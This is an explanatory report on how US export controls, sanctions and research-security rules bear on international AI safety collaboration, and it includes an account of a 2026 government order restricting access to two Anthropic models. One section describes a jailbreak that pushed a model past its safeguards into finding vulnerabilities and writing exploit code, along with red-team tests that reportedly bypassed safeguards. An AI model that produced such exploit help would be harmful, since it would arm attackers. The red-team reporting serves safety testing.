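# Export Controls and Sanctions Law as Constraints on Cross-Border AI Safety Collaboration

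## What are these rules, and what kinds of safety work do they reach?

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. It covers evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do; alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the aims people intend; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and safeguards against misuse. Researchers at universities, companies, non-profit organisations and government institutes in many countries often want to share papers, code, models and test results with colleagues abroad. Governments regulate some of that sharing. The United States, whose law reaches furthest, does so through export controls, economic sanctions and research-security policies.

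Whether export controls apply depends mainly on the item or information being transferred. Sanctions apply to dealings with particular people, organisations or countries, almost regardless of what the dealings are about. Research-security policies apply according to a project's funding and host institution.

A single project can fall under export controls, sanctions law and grant conditions at once. Suppose a laboratory at a US university, working under a federal grant, wants to send an unpublished testing program to a colleague at a university in China. Under export controls, the laboratory must check whether it needs a licence to send the program to that university. Under sanctions law, it must check whether Americans may deal with the colleague and the university at all. The terms of the grant may also oblige it to report the partnership. Meeting one of these requirements does not satisfy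 the others, and China and several US allies have their own rules that can apply to the same project.

### Export controls

US export controls began with weapons. They spread to commercial goods during the Second World War, tightened in the Cold War and loosened afterwards, when American firms faced stronger foreign competitors (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The controls now fall under two sets of regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs under a 1976 statute, cover weapons, other military items and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

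Most AI systems are civilian products, so safety researchers deal with the EAR far more often than the ITAR. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that need a licence for some or all destinations. A US-origin item that is not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will use it for. Cremean points out that people tend to overlook this.

The list entries that concern AI mostly cover hardware. For a time, the list also had an entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow anyone with enough computing power to run it. BIS created that entry for certain models in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it, and formally removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Controls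 based on recipient and use still apply to weights that a developer has not published.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A researcher in Boston who emails an unpublished program to Beijing has exported it, just as if they had mailed it on a disk. An export can be lawful, even without a licence. Published information and the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share openly, generally fall outside the EAR.

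A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Under this rule, a professor in California who shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student has exported it to China. The definition excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot easily read. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists conversation, visual inspection, electronic access and hands-on instruction among the forms of release.

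The Export Control Reform Act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, such as a refugee. The definition also covers organisations that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. An Indian citizen on a student visa is a foreign person until they receive a green card. The ITAR definition, in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, is similar and also names international organisations and foreign governments.

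The EAR assign a foreign person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A researcher who grew up as a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR a release to that researcher is an export to both countries.

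These definitions matter to AI laboratories because so many of their members are foreign. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a 2021 report by the National Foundation for American Policy, in which foreign nationals made up 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences and 74% in electrical engineering. But being a foreign person does not bar anyone from research. Stony Brook University tells its staff that most university research involves no deemed exports, because the information is either uncontrolled or falls under an exclusion.

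A licence is government permission for an export that the regulations would otherwise forbid. For instance, a company that wants a newly hired Chinese engineer to work with controlled chip designs applies to BIS before the engineer sees them. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions, biochemical firms and the medical and computer sectors as typical users of such deemed-export licences. Licence exceptions give standing permission to anyone who meets set conditions.

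The Entity List names foreign organisations and individuals to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. If a Chinese university is on the list, a US researcher may need a licence to send it unpublished software that an unlisted university in the same city could receive without one. BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *Entity List* records that the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Under BIS's published regulation, officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide whom to add or remove. Licence exceptions are unavailable for the specified items, with narrow exemptions. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions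 to certain affiliates of listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Sanctions

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US economic sanctions, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Some programmes restrict dealings with a whole country, such as Iran or North Korea. Others target particular people and organisations, which OFAC names on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list.

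OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* describes a list of those who belong to or act for targeted countries, and of others, such as terrorists and narcotics traffickers, listed under programmes that are not country-specific. OFAC blocks their assets, and US persons generally may not deal with them. For example, a US university could not pay a listed research institute to run even a harmless safety test.

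The SDN list and the Entity List are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in practice. The Entity List restricts what a US researcher may send to a listed organisation, but does not by itself forbid meeting the organisation's staff or writing a paper with them. The SDN list restricts nearly all dealings, although the law makes some allowance for exchanging information. A dispute over submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, involved how far that allowance extends.

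### Penalties under export and sanctions law

A criminal violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. IEEPA violations have the same criminal maximum and a fixed civil figure of $377,700, according to eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The ITAR civil maximum is $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value, according to *Addressing FAQs About the Consequences of ITAR Violations* by the training firm Learn Export Compliance. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that these 2025 civil figures still apply because a government shutdown prevented the publication of the price data needed for the 2026 adjustment.

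The export statute (text on govinfo) and IEEPA (copy on OpenJurist) both limit criminal punishment to wilful violations, but neither requires wilfulness for civil fines. A researcher who makes an honest mistake is therefore unlikely to go to prison, but the researcher's university may still have to pay a fine.

BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges. A person under a denial order may not take part in any way in a transaction subject to the EAR, and others may not take part in such a transaction with them. In urgent cases, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the person. A denial order could do more harm than a fine to a laboratory with partners or suppliers abroad.

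The largest recent penalties have fallen on the chip industry. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* lists a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which had exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List, and a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exports to listed companies. These cases involved commercial sales rather than shared evaluations or joint papers, but they show that BIS imposes large penalties for Entity List violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) observes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed.

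### Research-security policies

Research security refers to government and university policies that aim to stop foreign governments from misusing research. These policies don't come from a single statute or agency. Federal science funders, such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, require applicants to disclose foreign posts, funding and affiliations, and they attach conditions to grants. Universities add their own reviews, for instance of foreign travel, visitors and contracts.

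These policies can affect a collaboration that is lawful under export and sanctions law. For example, an American professor might hold a paid part-time post at a Chinese university and work there only on published research. The arrangement may involve no controlled technology or sanctioned party, but the professor could lose a grant and future funding by leaving the post off the grant application. A knowingly false statement can also lead to prosecution or to a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, which carries civil penalties of $14,308 to $28,619 per violation on top of damages.

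### The forms of cross-border safety work

Safety researchers work together across borders in eight main ways. They write papers together and meet at conferences. They share code, such as the software that runs an evaluation, and sometimes model weights, so that a colleague can examine or modify the model directly. A developer may give outside researchers access to a model before release, usually over the internet and without handing over the weights. Researchers pass on evaluation results, including results too sensitive to publish. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may test models jointly with counterparts abroad. Laboratories also employ foreign researchers.

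The table shows how each body of rules might apply to each form. Much safety work involves none of the conditions it lists.

| Form of work | Export controls | Sanctions | Research security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-written papers | Unpublished data, code and methods that co-authors exchange | Co-author or employer under sanctions | Disclosure of foreign ties and support |
| Conferences | Controlled information in talks or conversation | Services to participants under sanctions | Travel reviews and reports |
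| Shared code | Code that is not public | Recipient under sanctions | Grant conditions |
| Shared model weights | Unpublished weights, depending on recipient and use | Recipient under sanctions | Grant conditions |
| Access to unreleased models | Downloads, or release of controlled technology | User under sanctions | University reviews of foreign partners |
| Evaluation results | Unpublished results with controlled technical detail | Recipient under sanctions | Grant conditions |
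| Joint testing by government institutes | Models and technical data that change hands | Partner or country under sanctions | Vetting of partners and staff |
| Employment of foreign researchers | Deemed exports | Employee or home country under sanctions | Disclosure and screening |

The rules are least settled on access to unreleased models. BIS has long held that a company is not exporting when it hosts software on a US server and lets people abroad use it remotely, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley traces this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the November 2026 rule narrows it without overturning it. That rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of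 computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or certain other countries. It is aimed at heavy users of computing power rather than researchers who send test questions to a model. A June 2026 order on the US developer Anthropic's models bears more directly on who may use a model.

### Why researchers want this work and governments restrict it

The United States and China are interested in working together on AI safety because they lead in AI and use each other's technology. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gained ground with American companies. A flaw in a model from one country can therefore reach users in the other. In the same report, American technology leaders say that avoiding the worst outcomes depends on some cooperation with China. At a security conference in Beijing,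 Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for more dialogue on AI.

Governments restrict the exchange because the same technology has military and economic value. BIS (2026) states that the US aims to ensure that sensitive technologies "are not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security", while promoting the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate commerce. US officials have also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. China has accused the US of holding back Chinese companies to build a monopoly, and it also restricts some exchange itself.

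Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, restrict access to their models in China but also call for cooperation with China on safety. ABC News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that the United States should keep its limits on China's purchases of advanced chips, and that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

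## When does sharing AI research count as an export?

A US researcher can find out whether the EAR restrict a particular exchange by asking four questions in order:

1. Is the material public, or on its way to publication?
2. Does it come from fundamental research?
3. If neither, does the Commerce Control List cover it?
4. Who will receive it, and what will they use it for?

Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world, apart from a list of exclusions that includes published information and the results of fundamental research. People whose material and activities all fall outside the EAR "do not have any obligations under the EAR". People whose material is covered must then check the control list and the recipient, but they need a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

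Some safety research also falls outside the EAR because the regulations cover information only if it counts as "technology". A detailed account of how a company trained a model probably counts, while an essay on why the model might deceive its overseers probably does not.

### Published information

Unclassified technology or software is published once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists several ways to do this, including open subscriptions, public libraries and websites that anyone can visit. A researcher who puts an evaluation program in a public code repository has published it, and a colleague in Beijing may download it. A program kept in a private repository for project members is unpublished, no matter how many members there are.

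A talk counts as published, and so is excluded from export controls, when the organisers allow unlimited distribution at a meeting "generally accessible to the interested public". An invitation-only workshop does not clearly meet that standard, so a speaker who presents unpublished technical work there may have to rely on the fundamental research exclusion instead.

The exclusion also covers some material before publication. Researchers may send manuscripts, datasets, algorithms or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, organisers of open conferences, and other researchers doing fundamental research. They must intend the information to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. Because the exclusion depends on that intention, a later rejection should not make the earlier sharing a violation.

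This section of the EAR does not require researchers to ask the government before publishing. The ITAR, which cover military items, are stricter. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory managed by the University of California, tells its staff that the ITAR allow public release only after the responsible US agency approves it.

The EAR exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets separate conditions. Published files that are ready to run on a machine that makes firearms also stay under the EAR. The encryption exception is more likely to affect an AI safety project, for example one that builds its own tool for protecting model weights.

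Open-weight models, whose developers let the public download the weights, fit the published category well when anyone may copy and redistribute the weights. Some developers' terms limit who may use or redistribute them, and § 734.7 leaves open whether such terms are "restrictions upon its further dissemination."

### Fundamental research

The EAR do not cover software or technical information that arises during fundamental research or results from it, as long as the researchers intend to publish it. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The exclusion therefore applies to working code, interim results and conversations between colleagues, as well as the final paper.

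The definition applies wherever the research happens. Work by a company's safety team or an independent non-profit organisation can qualify if they are free to publish it and intend to. The ITAR definition, as Berkeley Lab notes, covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States.

Researchers can lose the exclusion through the agreements they sign or the decisions they make about their results. The table shows how BIS's rules apply to common sponsored research arrangements.

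| Arrangement | Does the exclusion still apply? |
|---|---|
| A sponsor may delay publication briefly to protect patent rights | Yes |
| A sponsor checks the manuscript only for confidential information that it supplied | Yes |
| A sponsor may veto publication of the findings | No, until the veto ends |
| A grant contains a general reminder about export control law | Yes |
| A federal funder bars non-US citizens from the project | Only if the researchers satisfy the government's controls and are free to publish |
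| Researchers volunteer a paper for US government review | Yes, once they release it in line with the review |
| Researchers decide to keep their code private | No, from the time of that decision |

The effect of non-disclosure agreements is less clear. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing one "related to research" makes the research subject to export control. The warning appears in the laboratory's discussion of the ITAR and is broader than the text of the EAR. For example, a company might lend a university confidential test data under an agreement that protects the data but leaves the university free to publish its findings. That looks compatible with the EAR, which let a sponsor check that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. If the agreement also covered the findings, the research would lose the exclusion.

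The exclusion does not apply to controlled technology or software that someone gives researchers for use in their work, even when the findings are free of controls. If a chip company gives a laboratory unpublished design documents, those documents remain under the EAR, and the laboratory may need a licence before it shows them to a Chinese student. The student can still work on the published results. The exclusion also does not cover physical equipment, because it applies only to technology and software.

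Safety researchers face an unusual difficulty because they sometimes withhold findings to protect the public. Suppose a group discovers a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards and decides not to publish it. The group has no commercial motive and no government has asked for secrecy, but the method is no longer "intended to be published", so on a plain reading of BIS's text, the exclusion no longer covers it. The group may still post the method publicly without consulting the EAR again, but before sending it privately to a trusted colleague in China, it has to check the control list and the recipient.

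The loss need not be permanent. Results qualify again once all restrictions on publishing them have expired or the parties have removed them.

### Code on the control list

Material that falls under neither exclusion needs a classification. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. An EAR99 item generally needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed destination or a restricted recipient, or is intended for a prohibited use.

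The list covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the software and technology for developing or producing that hardware. A program does not fall under those entries just because it runs on a controlled chip. An interpretability tool that records a model's internal activity, for example, reveals little about how to make the chip. Unpublished documents on the chip's design, however, could fall under those entries. Most evaluation scripts, training code and test questions therefore probably belong in EAR99, although an encryption feature or a specialised military function could change that.

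Researchers who are unsure may ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. BIS warns that nobody may rely on a classification as a finding that the item is subject to the EAR, so a university could receive one for a program that the fundamental research exclusion already excludes from the EAR. Anyone who needs a licence may also wait longer than before. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that BIS processed applications more slowly in that period, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

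EAR99 status also helps people who write technical standards, such as a common method for testing AI systems. BIS treats releases of EAR99 software and technology for this work as outside the EAR if the standard is public or the participants intend it to be.

A classification can change quickly. BIS can temporarily control an item while it decides whether to write a permanent entry, so code that is EAR99 now might need a licence later.

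### Model weights

The legal status of model weights has been less stable than that of code. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and put weights on the control list for the first time.

According to the preamble reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), US agencies had concluded that increasingly capable models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist in mass surveillance. BIS also saw large economic and social benefits in the same models when trustworthy organisations held them securely. It therefore chose a licensing system that favoured allies, rather than a general ban.

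The new entry, 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual computing steps). BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), this threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so it affected no existing model.

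The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence.

BIS also set a rule for developers who train an open model further and keep the result private. Under 4E091, the resulting model needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's total training operations, whichever was higher. For a model with a total of 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold was therefore 10^26. Academic fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with comparatively little extra training, would have stayed far below the threshold. A run of 10^21 operations, for example, is 25,000 times smaller than 2.5 × 10^25.

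The rule would have severely restricted safety work on the models it covered. An exporter would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country. Perkins Coie reports that BIS would have presumed denial for any recipient based outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, so a Chinese university would have had almost no chance of receiving them. A British university could have received the weights under a licence exception, but only if it stored them in a facility that met specified cybersecurity and staff-vetting standards.

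The rule was less strict for people working inside laboratories, waiving the deemed-export requirement for "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the United States or the partner countries. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could have worked with the weights, but a visiting researcher on a short fellowship may not have qualified for the waiver.

The rule also brought a foreign developer's model weights under the EAR if the model was above the threshold and trained on chips that the EAR controlled. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, extends this to foreign models altered by fine-tuning or by quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. A French company and a Canadian university could therefore have needed American permission to exchange a French model.

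None of this took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS did not enforce the rule, but its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in Part 734 in August 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which records that the government never enforced it.

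As of early December 2026, the list has no entry specifically for model weights. Published weights are outside the EAR. Unpublished weights that are in the United States or of US origin are generally subject to the EAR, and most seem to fall into EAR99. A researcher can probably send these to an unlisted university in China without a licence, provided that no restricted use or special notice from BIS applies. This is a large change from what the Diffusion Rule would have required, though BIS has not found that the weights of advanced models are harmless.

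Whether weights are technology or software is still unsettled. The distinction matters little when someone sends them abroad, because the EAR cover both. It can matter inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, which weights arguably resemble in that a machine runs them and people cannot easily read them. BIS, however, treated weights as technology in 2025 by placing them in entry 4E091, where the "E" marks technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on BIS's June 2026 order to Anthropic, also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The distinction seldom affects a laboratory while weights remain in EAR99, but it would if BIS restored 4E091.

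### The recipient and the use

The Entity List is the best-known restriction on recipients. Other rules restrict exports to military users in China, Russia and some other countries, and restrict work that supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Some of these rules cover what US persons do anywhere in the world, as well as items. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

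At Berkeley Lab, for example, staff must establish what is being exported, who will receive it, where it is going, and how it will be used. They run the recipient's name through screening software and look for warning signs. If the recipient is a Chinese university or research institute, they also consult the China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database of Chinese universities' military links that the US State Department helps fund. An institution can therefore attract extra scrutiny even if it is not on the Entity List.

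The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Forwarding unpublished American code from China to Singapore is a re-export, and handing it to a different organisation within China is an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence, depending on the code and the new recipient. When a foreign laboratory builds the code into its own program, the EAR generally do not cover that program if controlled US software makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the most heavily embargoed countries.

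Even companies with specialist staff can get these calculations wrong. Miller & Chevalier attribute the $252 million Applied Materials settlement partly to compliance staff who used a test from import law and wrongly concluded that equipment the company assembled in South Korea was foreign-made.

BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country, such as China. But a sender who knowingly gives someone the password needs a licence if sharing the unencrypted technology with that person would require one. A researcher may therefore keep encrypted files on a server in Germany, but cannot avoid a licence requirement by encrypting a file and giving a colleague in Beijing the key.

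### A collaboration in five steps

Suppose an alignment researcher at a US university works with a colleague at a university in China. The Chinese university is not on the Entity List, neither party is under sanctions, the project has no military purpose, and BIS has sent no letter about it. The colleague stays in China throughout.

The two researchers begin by writing a paper for an open conference. The US researcher may send drafts, data and algorithms to China without a licence, because the two intend to publish them. They may also discuss the work by video call. The paper is likely to cause trouble only if it includes controlled material from elsewhere, such as a chip company's unpublished design data. The regulations are less clear about technical notes that the researchers exchange but never plan to include in the paper. Those notes probably qualify as material arising during fundamental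 research if the researchers remain free to publish them and intend to.

The pair then exchange unpublished interpretability code. If they plan to release it with the paper, the fundamental research exclusion covers it and they need no licence. They can remove most of the doubt by posting the code publicly before they exchange it. If the US researcher decides to keep the code private, emailing it to China is an export, but it probably still doesn't need a licence because ordinary interpretability code doesn't match any entry on the control list.

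Many research groups fall between these cases because they publish a paper and intend to release the code, but never do. Part 734 does not specify how firm the intention to publish must be, or how long a group may take to act on it. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that software from research is subject to export controls if it is not open source. A dated release plan would give the researcher some evidence of intent if BIS later asked.

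Next, they fine-tune an open-weight model to test whether it learns to hide its mistakes. Both may download the original weights if the developer has published them without restrictions. They may also exchange the altered weights if they intend to publish them. If they keep the altered weights private and did the training in the United States, those weights are subject to the EAR even when the original model is Chinese, because the EAR cover items located there. They are still unlikely to need a licence now that BIS has removed 4E091. It is harder to tell whether the EAR apply if the colleague trains the model in China and combines it with private American code, because the two would then have to work out the share of controlled US content.

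The fourth exchange carries more risk. An American AI developer has given the US researcher results from its safety tests under a non-disclosure agreement, and the colleague in China wants to see them. Neither exclusion applies, because the results are unpublished and the researcher received them as an input. The agreement probably forbids the exchange even if the EAR allow it. If the company consents, the researcher must still check what the results contain.

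A table showing how often a model gave false answers may not count as technology, because nobody needs it to develop, produce or use the model. A report that explains how engineers changed the training to reduce those answers probably is technology, most likely classified as EAR99, and could go to an unlisted university without a licence. Details of how to design or produce a controlled chip would need a licence for China. Results about weapons-related abilities raise further questions. No clear line separates a test score from technical know-how, and a detailed evaluation report can contain both. Confidential results that a Chinese company sends to the United States also become subject to the EAR on arrival, and sending them back to China is an export.

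The joint paper can keep the fundamental research exclusion even if its authors receive the company's results. It remains covered if the company may check the manuscript only for its own confidential information, but not if the company can suppress the authors' conclusions.

Finally, the US researcher gives the colleague an account on the university's computing cluster, which contains advanced chips that the university could not ship to China without a licence. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts. On that view, the colleague may run experiments remotely. But if the colleague can download controlled software from the cluster, or read another project's controlled source code there, the university may have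 made an unlicensed export.

The November 2026 rule on remote access should not apply to this arrangement, because it applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. Chips that never leave an American campus don't meet that condition, because in the August 2026 version of Part 734 even an "in-country transfer" takes place within a foreign country. The November rule also amended Part 734, so the university should check the current definition.

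Two academics are also unlikely to use enough computing power to reach the licence threshold. A licence is required above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity. That is about 760 high-end chips of the time, using Perkins Coie's conversion for the 2025 chip quotas. A US university that placed a large shared cluster in another country would have to count more carefully because, according to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies across linked data centres as well as to single ones. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

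## Can foreign researchers be barred from using a model?

For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers and testers abroad. No court has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose it. The department's legal case is fairly good for employees who can handle a model's weights, and much weaker for people who only type a question and read the reply.

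### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a customer in Toronto or to a Canadian engineer on a work visa at its San Francisco headquarters,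 but not to a Canadian colleague with a green card.

Formally, this was a licence requirement rather than a ban. But Anthropic had no licence and only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

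The department relaxed the order in two steps. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the approved group contained over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days a foreign employee of Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for the safer Fable 5.

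On 30 June the department lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Accounts differ on whether any controls on Mythos 5 remained. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the department removed the restrictions on both models, while S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including international ones.

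### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

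David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, exposing a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the single exploit.

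If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence would have gained the United States little, at least for this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but some outside specialists took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon paper and said "it's not a jailbreak", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company.

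Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic describes it as the most effective model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concludes that these reported abilities gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis, though the law firm doubts the legal reasoning.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

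### Foreign staff and outside testers

As the two letters were worded, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and eighteen days for Fable 5. Anthropic's two statements do not give the number of staff affected or describe any safety work that stopped. Press reports named individual researchers, but Anthropic declined to confirm details about them. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

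More is known about outside testers. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute joined US officials and private organisations in trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both models. In the same debate, a member of the Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed the testing but did not comment on that claim.

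The order's terms covered the institute because it is a foreign organisation. The minister did not say whether the institute had kept any access, only that Britain was in touch with the US government. British officials asked Washington for an exemption. In mid-June, Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that they had made little progress.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Project Glasswing before the order, then learned it would not get access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some companies, such as Cisco, kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, throughout, so the shutdown affected only some of the outside work on Anthropic's most capable systems.

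Access for British testers became uncertain again in September, this time without any export order. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to the UK institute, although comparable US organisations had access. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying "they're American companies" and reports the official's explanation that this was the policy for every new frontier model (the most capable models of the time). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that officials wanted to secure US systems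 before partners saw the models.

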